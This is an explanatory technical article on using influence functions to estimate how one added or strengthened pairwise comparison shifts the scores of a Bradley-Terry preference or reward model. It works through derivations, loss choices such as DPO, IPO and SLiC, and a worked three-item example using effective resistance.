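# How one added pairwise comparison shifts a learned preference model's scores: influence-function analysis

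## The score model and the question of one more comparison

Influence-function analysis of a preference model estimates, without retraining the model, how its scores would change if one more comparison were added to its training data. A preference model turns judgements of the form "a is better than b" into a score for each item, with higher scores for the items people prefer. The items may be chess players, videos, job candidates or chatbot answers.

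Suppose an analyst has fitted such a model to several thousand comparisons and then receives one more judgement, that a is better than b. The analyst wants to know how far a's score will move relative to b's, and which other scores will move too. The sure way to find out is to add the judgement to the data and refit the model. This takes very little compute for a table of fifty chess players, but a great deal for a large neural network or when the analyst wants to try ten thousand candidate judgements one at a time. The influence function, which is the derivative of a fitted quantity with respect to the weight of one data point, approximates the effect of every candidate judgement from a single fit.

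People who collect labels want to know how much one more comparison would shift the scores because judgements cost money, and a pair whose verdict would barely move any score may not be worth asking about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) counts active learning and experimental design, which study what to ask next, among the statistical tools for training chatbots on human preferences. Auditors of a reward model (the preference model that supplies a chatbot's training signal) want to trace an odd score back to the judgements behind it. Publishers of rankings want to know whether one careless click could reorder a list. One such publisher is Tournesol, a platform that asks volunteers which of two videos its recommender should promote more often. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) developed its scoring method in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for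 Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, and they wanted to bound the effect of any one comparison because misclicks are common online.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard preference model goes back to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each item i has a score s_i, and the probability that a beats b depends only on the gap between their scores:

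P(a beats b) = σ(s_a − s_b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. We write s_ab for the score difference s_a − s_b. If a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.4, then s_ab = 0.8 and a wins with probability 0.69. Older papers often use positive strengths γ_i = e^(s_i), for which the same probability is γ_a / (γ_a + γ_b).

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. This amounts to minimising a total loss, to which each comparison contributes one term. A win of a over b contributes

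loss = −log σ(s_ab).

In the example, this term is 0.37. If b had won, it would have been 1.17, because b has the lower score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is logistic regression in another notation, with each comparison as a row of data that has +1 in a's column, −1 in b's column and zeros elsewhere.

Some platforms collect graded comparisons, which also record how much better a is, as a number r between −1 and 1. For these, the 2023 paper by Fageot and colleagues uses a loss of the form Φ(s_ab) − r·s_ab, where Φ is a convex function whose slope Φ′(s_ab) equals the average grade that the model predicts. If r can only be −1 or +1, this loss gives a win probability of σ(2s_ab) rather than σ(s_ab), so the same probability corresponds to a score difference half as large.

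The model assumes that the comparisons are independent once the scores are known, and that a single ordering of the items underlies them all. Circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, break the second assumption. There are n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n items, but Fang and colleagues note that the model has only n − 1 free parameters to fit them. Influence analysis doesn't correct a badly specified model, because it predicts what refitting that same model would produce.

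### Three kinds of score function

The formula does not specify where the scores come from. In the simplest version, each item has its own free score, and these scores are the model's parameters. That suits a league table or a ranking of language models, but it does not generalise. If nobody has compared item c with anything, the data contain no information about c, even if c closely resembles a popular item.

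A linear score function fixes this by giving each item a list of features x_i and setting s_i = θ·x_i, where θ holds one weight per feature. The score difference is then θ·(x_a − x_b), and fitting becomes a logistic regression on feature differences. The features may be hand-picked, such as a video's channel, or come from a language model. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal summary of a prompt and response as features, which for LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A comparison between a and b now changes the weights, so it can change the score of every item that has the relevant features.

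Neural reward models go further. Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, attach a new one that produces a single number, and then usually train all the parameters together. The score is no longer a linear function of the parameters, and the loss may have many minima, so "the" fitted model becomes a looser notion. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, nevertheless write all three kinds in one form:

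L(θ) = R(θ) + sum over comparisons of ℓ(s_ab(θ), r),

where ℓ is the loss of one comparison and R is an optional regularisation term. Their form also covers Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. There the score of a response is, up to scale, the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than a reference model does. A further term depends on the prompt alone and cancels out of s_ab.

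### Only differences are identified

Adding 5 to every score changes no score difference and no predicted probability. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, so the analyst has to set it by convention. One convention fixes a chosen reference item at zero, as the R packages BradleyTerry2 and prefmod do. The other makes the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) proved in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. They also showed in examples that when the reference item is badly chosen, its uncertainty carries over to the scores of all the other items.

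The change in the gap s_ab after one more comparison is the same under either convention, but the change in a's own score depends on which one is used. If b is the reference item, its score stays fixed at zero, so the whole shift in the gap appears as a rise in a's score. Under the sum-to-zero rule, the same shift is typically split between a rise in a's score and a fall in b's. A statement such as "this comparison lowered b's score by 0.1 points" is therefore meaningful only if the convention is specified.

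However, a constraint does not guarantee a finite fit. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, repeats an argument that Lester Ford made in 1957. If the items can be split into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data don't determine the gap between the groups' scores. If one group has won every comparison between them, a wider gap always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. Ford showed that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An undefeated chess player violates this condition. The player's first defeat can change their score from infinite to finite, and a derivative cannot describe that jump.

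Regularisation removes these problems at once. The usual choice is a Gaussian prior, which treats each score as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. It adds one term to the loss:

R = (1 / 2v) × sum of s_i².

The Gaussian prior penalizes large scores, so a unique finite fit always exists. The scores also sum to zero without an added constraint. Each comparison pulls one item up as hard as it pulls the other down, so at the minimum the prior's pulls, s_i / v for each item, must also sum to zero. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, tested several proposed priors against four requirements for rating sports teams, including that the method treat teams interchangeably. The Gaussian was one of two illustrated proposals that met all four.

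A drawback of the prior is that the influence of a comparison now depends on v. For grades between −1 and 1, Fageot and colleagues proved in 2023 that adding or altering one comparison can move the whole list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most 4√2·v. Without a prior, the shift has no upper bound. With v = 1 the bound is about 5.7, which is loose, since most scores lie between −2 and 2 under the prior.

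### Gradient and Hessian

Two derivatives of the loss carry the rest of the analysis. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. For a single win of a over b it is

gradient = −(1 − p) × ∇s_ab, with p = σ(s_ab),

where ∇s_ab is the list of slopes of the score difference. The factor 1 − p is the residual, the gap between the reported outcome and the predicted one. An upset has a residual near 1 and pulls hard on the parameters, while a win that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly pulls at all. At the fitted parameters the pulls of all the comparisons and of the regularisation term add up to zero. A new comparison upsets that balance by the amount of its own gradient.

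How far the parameters then travel depends on curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at the fitted parameters. When the scores are linear in the parameters, each comparison adds

p(1 − p) × ∇s_ab ∇s_abᵀ

to H. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one side wins 99 times in 100, so close contests hold the scores in place far more firmly than foregone conclusions do. Who won makes no difference to this term. A Gaussian prior with one free score per item adds 1/v to every diagonal entry of H. With neither a prior nor a constraint, H is flat in the direction that shifts all scores together, and it has no inverse. The influence formula needs that inverse, so identification matters for the calculation as well as for the reading of the scores.

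H here is a sum over comparisons, but much machine-learning software minimises the average loss, whose Hessian is N times smaller for N comparisons. Mixing the two conventions makes the influence estimate wrong by a factor of N.

### Adding, reweighting and regrading

Evidence in favour of a over b can enter the data in several ways, and analysts easily confuse them.

Adding a comparison adds a new term ℓ(s_ab, r) to the total loss. The term's pull on the score difference equals its residual, which is 1 − p for a binary win or r − Φ′(s_ab) for a graded comparison. Raising the weight of an existing comparison from 1 to 1 + ε adds ε times the same term, so the pull is ε times the residual. A weight of 2 has the same effect as entering the comparison twice. Fractional weights make sense, and Hunter remarks that the standard fitting algorithm handles them easily. Influence functions rely on fractional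 weights because they take the derivative at a vanishingly small ε.

Raising the value of a graded comparison from r to r′ works differently. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, write out the change. The Φ term was already in the loss and stays as it was, so the new loss is

L − (r′ − r) × s_ab.

The pull is now r′ − r, which does not depend on the residual. The extra term is also linear in s_ab, so it adds no curvature, whereas a new comparison does.

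Adding a comparison that favours a can lower s_ab, even though raising the grade of an existing comparison raises it. Take the version of the graded model in which two equally good items would produce every grade between −1 and 1 equally often. At s_ab = 2, that model predicts an average grade of 0.54. Suppose the data already contain one comparison that favours a by 0.3. Adding a second judgement of 0.3 lowers s_ab because 0.3 is less than the model predicted. Doubling the weight of the existing comparison also lowers s_ab, but changing its grade from 0.3 to 0.4 raises it. Bareilles and colleagues therefore restrict their result on added comparisons to judgements at the very top of the scale, where the grade always exceeds the predicted average.

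The same contrast appears in binary data when someone corrects a mistaken verdict. Switching the winner from b to a subtracts exactly s_ab from the loss, which gives a pull of 1 whatever the scores were. In the opening example, where a wins with probability 0.69, adding a new win for a accounts for 0.31 of that pull, and removing b's win accounts for the other 0.69.

Throughout, *adding* means putting a new comparison into the data, and *strengthening* means raising the weight or the grade of one already there.

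### Where influence functions come from

Influence functions are much older than reward models. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator and used it to judge how well the estimator withstands small changes in the data. Statisticians working on regression worried that a handful of cases could dominate a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, argued that analysts need to be able to find those cases and decide what to do with them. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended such diagnostics to logistic regression, building them from quantities that the fitting procedure already produces. Since the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, that work applies to it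 almost directly.

Most of these diagnostics compared a fit that included a case with a fit that left it out. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, objected that this comparison can miss how the fit changes at weights in between. He constructed two cases in a linear regression whose deletion would change the fitted values by the same amount, but near full weight the fit was far more sensitive to one than to the other. By his formula, the curvatures of the two influence graphs differ by a factor of almost 400. The same gap between a derivative and a deletion arises whenever someone uses an influence function to predict the effect of a whole comparison.

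Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They showed how to compute the shift in a trained model's prediction if one training example had slightly more weight, for models whose Hessian is too large to write out.

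## Deriving the first-order effect of an added or strengthened comparison

At the fitted parameters the slope of the total loss is zero, and after a refit it must be zero again. The influence formula follows from this fact. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the total loss L(θ) on the existing data, and let a new win of a over b enter with a small weight ε. The loss becomes

L(θ) + ε × ℓ(s_ab), with ℓ(s_ab) = −log σ(s_ab).

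This loss equals the original loss at ε = 0 and includes one full added comparison at ε = 1. The influence function is the derivative of the loss's minimizer with respect to ε, evaluated at ε = 0.

### The derivation

Write θ(ε) for the minimiser at weight ε, and g_ab for ∇s_ab, the gradient of the score difference. The slope of the new loss must vanish at θ(ε):

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε × (1 − p) × g_ab = 0.

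Here p = σ(s_ab) and g_ab also depend on θ(ε), so the equation usually can't be solved for θ(ε) explicitly. The implicit function theorem still gives the derivative of θ(ε) if the equation holds at ε = 0, its left side is smooth, and the matrix of derivatives of the left side with respect to θ is invertible at θ = θ*, ε = 0. Under these conditions, each small ε has exactly one solution near θ*, and that solution varies smoothly with ε. The new term vanishes at ε = 0, so the matrix that must be invertible is the Hessian H.

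Now differentiate the equation with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term gives H × dθ/dε. The second gives −(1 − p) × g_ab, plus a part that still carries a factor of ε and therefore vanishes:

H × dθ/dε − (1 − p) × g_ab = 0.

Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the result:

dθ/dε = (1 − p) × H⁻¹ g_ab.

The term that vanished contains the curvature that the new comparison adds to the loss. That curvature matters again when the comparison is added at full weight.

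Analysts usually care about something computed from the parameters: a score, a gap between two scores, or the error on a held-out set. For any such quantity q, the chain rule multiplies the result on the left by the gradient of q:

dq/dε = (1 − p) × ∇qᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab.

### What the three factors measure

The residual 1 − p measures how surprising the verdict is. The inverse Hessian measures how weakly the existing data constrain the parameters in each direction. The gradient ∇q measures how strongly q depends on the parameters that the comparison moves.

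Suppose an analyst scores chatbot answers by two features, accuracy and brevity, with one weight for each. The data contain about 80 close contests between answers that differ by one unit of accuracy and nothing else, and about 8 between answers that differ by one unit of brevity and nothing else. Each close contest adds about 0.25 to the curvature, so H is roughly a diagonal matrix with entries 20 and 2. Answer a is one unit more accurate and one unit briefer than b, which makes g_ab = (1, 1), and the model gives a a 60% chance of winning. If a wins, the residual is 0.4, and

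dθ/dε = 0.4 × (1/20, 1/2) = (0.02, 0.2).

The score difference s_ab therefore rises at a rate of 0.22 per unit of weight, and ten elevenths of that rise come from brevity. Answer a had the same advantage on both features, but the 80 earlier contests already constrain the accuracy weight tightly, so the win mostly raises the brevity weight. If the model had given answer a only a 40% chance of winning, the residual would have been 0.6 and the rate 0.33.

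The same calculation applies to pairs other than the one just compared. For two other answers that differ only by one unit of accuracy, the gap changes at a rate of only 0.02. If answer c is one unit longer than answer d and equally accurate, s_cd falls at a rate of 0.2. A judgement about a and b can therefore lower an unrelated answer's relative score because that answer shares a feature with the loser.

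Dropping any of the factors gives wrong answers. Koh and Liang tested this on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. When they left out the residual, they overestimated the influence of many training images that the model already classified with confidence. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the prediction, although many harmed it. They describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points.

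### Why the score difference rises

Setting q = s_ab makes the gradient of q equal to g_ab, so the same vector stands on both sides of the inverse Hessian:

ds_ab/dε = (1 − p) × g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab.

The residual of a win is always positive. The other factor, g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab, is also positive if g_ab is not zero and H is positive definite (vᵀHv > 0 for every non-zero vector v). If u = H⁻¹ g_ab, then g_ab = Hu and the factor equals uᵀHu, which is positive because u is not zero. A small extra weight on "a beats b" therefore raises a's score relative to b's, whatever the other comparisons contain and however complicated the score function is.

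This is Theorem 1 of Bareilles and colleagues, who call the property local pairwise monotonicity. It is local both because the weight ε must be small and because the theorem compares θ* only with minima in its neighbourhood. One corollary covers Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), where a larger s_ab means that the probability of the preferred response has risen relative to that of the rejected one. Both probabilities can still fall, because the theorem constrains only their ratio.

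The theorem guarantees that the result holds for sufficiently small weights, but it doesn't give an upper limit. Bareilles and colleagues argue that an infinitesimal weight is close to practice because training sets are so large. This is reasonable when many comparisons bear on the same parameters, but less so for an item that appears in only two or three comparisons, since a new one is then a large share of the evidence. When the loss is convex in the parameters and the regularisation is strongly convex, their Theorem 3 extends the result for the sign of the effect, but not its size, to whole comparisons.

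The factor g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab is the same whoever wins. If b wins instead, the residual acts in the other direction and s_ab changes at the rate −p × g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab. By the model's own reckoning a wins with probability p, so the two possible movements average out to zero:

p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0.

Before the judgement is known, the model's expected first-order change in the gap is therefore zero. The expected absolute change is 2p(1 − p) × g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab, which is largest for closely matched items whose gap the existing data constrain only weakly. Someone buying labels can compute this for every candidate pair before buying any.

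### What each assumption does

The derivation differentiates the gradient of the loss, so the scores, the loss and the regularisation term must all have two continuous derivatives. Bareilles and colleagues formally assume only one derivative of the scores, but their proof uses the Hessian of the total loss, which contains the scores' second derivatives. Networks built from rectified linear units, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, have kinks where the derivatives do not exist. Modern language models typically use smooth units.

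The derivation assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero at the starting parameters. If an engineer stopped training early, further training would move the parameters even without a new comparison. A refit would then combine the effect of the comparison with a shift of roughly −H⁻¹∇L from the unfinished training. In a large dataset, the leftover gradient can easily exceed the gradient of one comparison, in which case the difference between the old and new models reveals little about the comparison's effect.

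The derivation assumes that the Hessian H is positive definite. The implicit function theorem requires H to be invertible, and the sign argument requires it to be positive definite. Invertibility fails when the loss has a flat direction, as it does without a prior if no comparison links two groups of items. The first win by an item in one group over an item in the other then has no finite influence, because the best-fitting gap between the groups' scores becomes infinite.

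An invertible Hessian can still have a direction of negative curvature, as at a saddle point. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 2 and −1, and g_ab = (1, 1), then g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab = 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. The formula still describes how the stationary point moves, but adding a win for a lowers s_ab at that point. Linear scores with the Bradley-Terry loss cannot produce negative curvature. With nonlinear scores, each comparison also adds −(1 − p) × ∇²s_ab to the Hessian, which can contribute positive or negative curvature.

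**The score difference must respond to the parameters.** If g_ab = 0, the new term has zero gradient at θ*, so the old fit remains a stationary point at any weight and the scores do not change. In a linear model, this happens when a and b have identical features, because their scores are then always equal and no number of comparisons can separate them. The assumption is needed only to show that the gap strictly increases. Without it, the gap may stay the same but does not fall.

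The slope of ℓ has to be negative at every value of s_ab, so that a win for *a* always pushes the score difference up. Bradley-Terry satisfies this because 1 − p never reaches zero, but several losses used to train chatbots do not.

### IPO, SLiC and the shape of the loss

For a general loss, −ℓ′(s_ab) takes the place of the residual:

dθ/dε = −ℓ′(s_ab) × H⁻¹ g_ab.

This factor is the comparison's pull on the score difference. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several training methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ, and that each choice corresponds to a known classification loss. The table gives the pull for the losses listed in that paper.

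| Loss for a win of a over b | ℓ(s) | Pull, −ℓ′(s) | Pull at s = 0 | Pull at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry, DPO) | log(1 + e^(−s)) | 1 − σ(s) | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Squared (IPO) | (s − 1)² | 2(1 − s) | 2 | −2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − s) | 1 below s = 1, 0 above | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−s) | e^(−s) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − s)² | 2 × max(0, 1 − s) | 2 | 0 |
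| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^s)² | 2e^s / (1 + e^s)³ | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Tang and colleagues require the loss to slope downwards at s = 0, and all six losses do. Theorem 1 requires the stronger condition that the loss slopes downwards everywhere.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) meets the first requirement but fails the second. Its loss pulls the score difference towards a fixed target, 1 in this scaling. If the current gap is 2, another comparison favouring a has a pull of −2, so it narrows the gap. The influence formula still holds and correctly predicts that s_ab will fall.

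When one response wins every comparison, the logistic loss keeps rewarding a wider gap without limit, which Tang and colleagues describe as a known failure of DPO. The squared loss prevents this by setting a target for the gap. But this treats "a is better" as "a is better by exactly 1", so a user who adds a sincere vote for a can reduce a's lead.

A weaker property survives for every smooth loss. Setting q equal to the new comparison's own loss gives

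dℓ/dε = −ℓ′(s_ab)² × g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab,

which is never positive at a minimum with a positive definite Hessian. Extra weight on a comparison always makes the model fit that comparison at least as well, to first order. With Bradley-Terry a better fit to a's win means a larger gap, while with IPO it means a gap closer to 1.

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) fails for a different reason. Its hinge loss falls linearly until the gap reaches a margin and is zero from there on. The loss has no derivative at the margin and no curvature elsewhere, so in a linear model comparisons add nothing to H, and the regularisation alone has to make H invertible. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which applied the method to human preference data, combined an adjustable margin with a second term that keeps the model close to its supervised starting point. This term supplies curvature that the hinge lacks.

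How badly does the kink damage the estimates? Koh and Liang tested a hinge loss on the same task of separating 1s from 7s. They set the derivatives at the kink to zero, computed the influence of removing each of the 100 most influential training images, and retrained without each one. The estimates were considerably too large. A straight line carries no information about how near a training point is to the kink, where its pull would stop. They then left the trained model as it was and replaced the hinge, in the influence calculation only, with the smooth curve

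t × log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. At t = 0.001 the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.95, and at t = 0.1 it was still 0.91. At t = 1 the curve is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss with s shifted by 1. Their data were images rather than preferences, but the repair concerns only the shape of the loss and should carry over to linear preference models.

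The truncated quadratic has the same problem in a milder form, because its curvature jumps at s = 1. The Savage loss always pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, but it flattens out for large upsets. A comparison whose winner trails by more than about 0.69 adds negative curvature, so the Hessian may not be positive definite if the dataset has many upsets.

### Graded comparisons

When people also report how much better a is, the pull depends on the grade r. The generalised Bradley-Terry models of Fageot and colleagues start from a "root law" f, the distribution of grades that people would give to two equally good items. A score difference tilts this distribution towards the better item:

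P(r given s_ab) is proportional to f(r) × e^(r × s_ab).

To make the probabilities add up to 1, we divide by the average of e^(r × s_ab) under the root law. We write Φ(s_ab) for the logarithm of that average. The negative logarithm of the whole expression, after dropping a constant, is the loss Φ(s_ab) − r × s_ab introduced earlier.

The second derivative Φ″(s_ab) is the variance of the grade under the model, just as Φ′(s_ab) is its expected value. With linear scores, each graded comparison adds Φ″(s_ab) × g_ab g_abᵀ to the Hessian. The binary factor p(1 − p) is a special case, the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

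Adding a graded comparison with weight ε gives a pull of r − Φ′(s_ab), so

dθ/dε = (r − Φ′(s_ab)) × H⁻¹ g_ab.

If the reported grade equals the expected one, the new term has no slope at the old fit and no score changes.

The expected grade depends on the root law, which is the distribution of grades for equally good items. At s_ab = 1, the expected grade is 0.31 if the root law is uniform on [−1, 1], 0.34 if people choose among 21 evenly spaced grades, as on Tournesol, and 0.76 if only −1 and 1 are allowed. Under a Gaussian root law with variance 1, Φ(s) = s²/2 and the expected grade is s. A new grade of 0.5 would therefore widen a gap of 1 under the uniform law and narrow it under the Gaussian one.

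Theorem 1 covers only additions at the top grade, and a Gaussian scale has no top grade. The theorem doesn't cover IPO for the same reason. IPO's loss (s − 1)² equals 2 × (s²/2 − s) plus a constant, which is twice the Gaussian loss for a grade of 1. An IPO verdict therefore behaves like a moderate grade on an unlimited scale, and it lowers any gap that already exceeds 1.

Binary data fit the same scheme, but the units depend on how wins and losses are coded. If a win is r = 1/2 and a loss is r = −1/2, then Φ′(s) = σ(s) − 1/2, and the pull of a win is 1 − p. If they are coded as 1 and −1, the pull is 2(1 − p), but the scores are half as large. The estimated change in a's probability of winning is the same under both codings.

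When a grade rises from r to r + ε, the loss changes only by −ε × s_ab, as Fageot and colleagues showed. The zero-gradient condition becomes ∇L(θ(ε)) − ε × g_ab = 0, and differentiating it at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ g_ab.

The formula for the effect of raising a grade contains no residual. If g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab = 0.5, raising a grade by 0.1 raises s_ab by about 0.05, whether the old grade was −0.6 or 0.6. Adding a new comparison with a grade of 0.6, where the model expected 0.54, raises s_ab at a rate of 0.03 per unit of weight, because the effect is proportional to the residual of 0.06.

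Theorem 2 of Bareilles and colleagues states that this kind of strengthening always raises s_ab locally. The theorem keeps the conditions on the gradient, the Hessian and g_ab. Instead of a top grade, it requires that grades fill an interval, so that a small increase is possible, and that a higher grade always means a stronger upward pull. Every generalised Bradley-Terry loss on an interval qualifies, including the Gaussian one. The strengthening raises the grades of all comparisons between a and b together, except those already at the maximum. If k of them can rise, the effect is k times as large.

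A binary verdict cannot change by a small amount, but an analyst can gradually move weight from the old verdict to the new one. Koh and Liang derived the general rule that the influence of such a replacement is the influence of the new data point minus that of the old one. For a graded comparison, Φ′(s_ab) cancels in the subtraction and leaves (r′ − r) × H⁻¹ g_ab, in agreement with Theorem 2. When a verdict switches from b to a, r′ − r = 1, so the result is H⁻¹ g_ab.

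### The standard influence function with a preference loss

For any training example z with loss ℓ(z), the influence function in the machine-learning literature is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −(1 − p) × g_ab. Substituting it into the general influence-function formula cancels the minus signs and gives the formula derived above, so results and software for general influence functions also apply to comparisons. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this substitution for chatbot reward models to find biased labels.

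Koh and Liang derive the general formula without the implicit function theorem. They expand the zero-gradient condition around θ* and solve for the change in the parameters, which gives −(H + ε∇²ℓ)⁻¹ × ε∇ℓ. They then drop terms of higher order in ε, which removes ε∇²ℓ from the inverse. They note that this argument is not fully rigorous. The implicit function theorem makes it rigorous by guaranteeing that the solution exists and is smooth in ε.

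An analyst who wants the effects of ten thousand candidate comparisons on a single q can save computation by multiplying H⁻¹ by ∇q first. This means solving Hu = ∇q once, then computing only the residual and the product uᵀg_ab for each candidate. Koh and Liang use this shortcut to score every training example against one test example.

### Signs, factors of n and the choice of q

Published influence values follow different conventions, and a number taken from one paper can have the wrong size or sign in another's formula.

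| Work | Training loss | Quantity reported | A positive value means that more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareilles and colleagues | sum | change in s_ab | widens the gap in a's favour |
| Koh and Liang | mean | change in the loss on a test example | makes the prediction worse |
| Min and colleagues | mean | change in the loss on a validation set | makes the model worse |

When the loss is a mean over n comparisons, one full comparison has weight 1/n instead of 1, which offsets the smaller Hessian. Min and colleagues used n = 15,000 in their experiments, so multiplying their influence values by 1 instead of 1/15,000 would overstate the effect of one comparison by a factor of 15,000.

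Regularisation adds a smaller complication when an engineer minimises the mean loss plus a fixed penalty λR. Refitting on n + 1 comparisons is equivalent to minimising the summed loss plus (n + 1)λR, so adding a comparison also raises the total penalty from nλR to (n + 1)λR. This causes a small extra shrinkage of −λH⁻¹∇R, where H comes from the summed loss. The influence formula leaves this term out.

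Deleting a comparison reverses the sign of the effect, with a weight of −1 under a summed loss and −1/n under a mean loss. Some papers also include a minus sign in the definition of influence. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reports minus the derivative of the test loss, so a positive score means that a training example supports the prediction. Min and colleagues would give the same example a negative score.

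That paper also standardises the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Dividing removes the units, so the results no longer estimate the size of a change. Subtracting the average has no effect at an exact minimum without regularisation, because the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero there, and so do their influences on any q. So if the influences of all the existing comparisons on an unregularised model do not sum to zero, either the code is wrong or the training has not converged.

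The choice of q affects what the influence measures as well as its sign. For a held-out comparison in which c beat d, the influence on the loss equals −(1 − p_cd) times the influence on the score difference s_cd, where p_cd is the predicted probability that c wins. If the model already gives c a 99% chance, the loss changes by only one hundredth as much as the score difference. A score difference is therefore the better choice of q for measuring how far scores will move. A validation loss measures whether predictions get better or worse on the chosen examples. Min and colleagues use a validation set in which the preferred answers are concise, so a large positive influence flags training comparisons that may reward length for its own sake.

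## Calculating the effect when each item has its own score

If every item has its own free score, the gradient g_ab of the score difference has +1 in the entry for a, −1 in the entry for b and zeros everywhere else. The influence formula then becomes a calculation on a network, which an analyst can do by hand for a small table.

### The Hessian as a network

Each item is a node, and an edge joins every pair of items that people have compared. A single comparison of a with b contributes p(1 − p) × g_ab g_abᵀ to the Hessian. This product has four non-zero entries: p(1 − p) on the diagonal for a and again for b, and −p(1 − p) in the two cells where a and b meet. If people have compared the pair n_ab times, the contributions add up to the weight of the edge:

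w_ab = n_ab × p(1 − p).

The full matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian. The off-diagonal entry for two items is minus the weight of their edge, or zero if nobody has compared them. Each item's diagonal entry is the total weight of its edges. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) both use this matrix to work out how accurately the model recovers the true scores.

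Every row of a Laplacian sums to zero, so it has no inverse without a constraint. The analyst can fix one item at zero and delete its row and column. The pseudo-inverse, which Wu and colleagues use, gives the corresponding result for scores that sum to zero. Either way, the first-order effect of a new win on its own score difference is

ds_ab/dε = (1 − p) × R_ab, where R_ab = g_abᵀ H⁻¹ g_ab.

R_ab is the effective resistance between a and b. It measures how weakly the existing comparisons tie the two items together.

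### Resistance in series and in parallel

The term comes from electrical circuits, but the same arithmetic applies to springs, which are easier to picture. In the spring version, each item is a bead on a rod, and every compared pair is joined by a spring whose stiffness is the weight of the edge. A new win for a over b pulls a up and b down with a force equal to the residual, and the beads move until the springs balance the pull. R_ab is how far the gap between a and b widens per unit of force.

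Two springs joined end to end each carry the full force, so their stretches add up. An edge of weight w has resistance 1/w, and the resistances of edges in a chain add up in the same way (the series rule). Two springs side by side between the same beads share the force, and their stiffnesses add up (the parallel rule), so two separate routes of equal resistance have half the resistance of one. The tie between two items therefore weakens as the chain of comparisons connecting them gets longer, and strengthens as independent routes are added.

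Chen also notes that strengthening an edge anywhere in the network never raises the resistance between any pair, and that the resistance from a to c is never more than the resistance from a to b plus that from b to c. Any intermediate item therefore gives an upper limit for a pair that nobody has compared. The first property holds for fixed edge weights, but real weights depend on the scores. If new data widen the score gap between two items, p(1 − p) shrinks on their existing edge.

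A new comparison between a and b changes no other gap by more than s_ab. This follows from the maximum principle, which Han and colleagues use in their proofs. The score of any other item in the network changes by a weighted average of the changes in its neighbours' scores, so it cannot rise more than a's score or fall more than b's.

### A worked example

Suppose A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beat C in 6 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. The comparisons form a chain and there is no prior, so the model can match both records exactly, with predicted win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. The score differences are s_AB = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and s_BC = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which makes s_AC = 1.253. The model therefore gives A a 0.778 chance of beating C.

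The edge weights are 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1 for A and B, and 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 for B and C. The Hessian is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| **B** | −2.1 | 4.5 | −2.4 |
| **C** | 0 | −2.4 | 2.4 |

The only route from A to C runs through B, so the series rule gives

R_AC = 1/2.1 + 1/2.4 = 0.476 + 0.417 = 0.893.

Now add the judgement "A beats C". Its residual is 1 − 0.778 = 0.222, and the first-order estimate of the change in s_AC is

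0.222 × 0.893 = 0.198.

A refit gives 0.175, so the estimate is slightly too large. If C had won instead, the residual would have been 0.778 in the other direction and s_AC would have fallen by an estimated 0.694.

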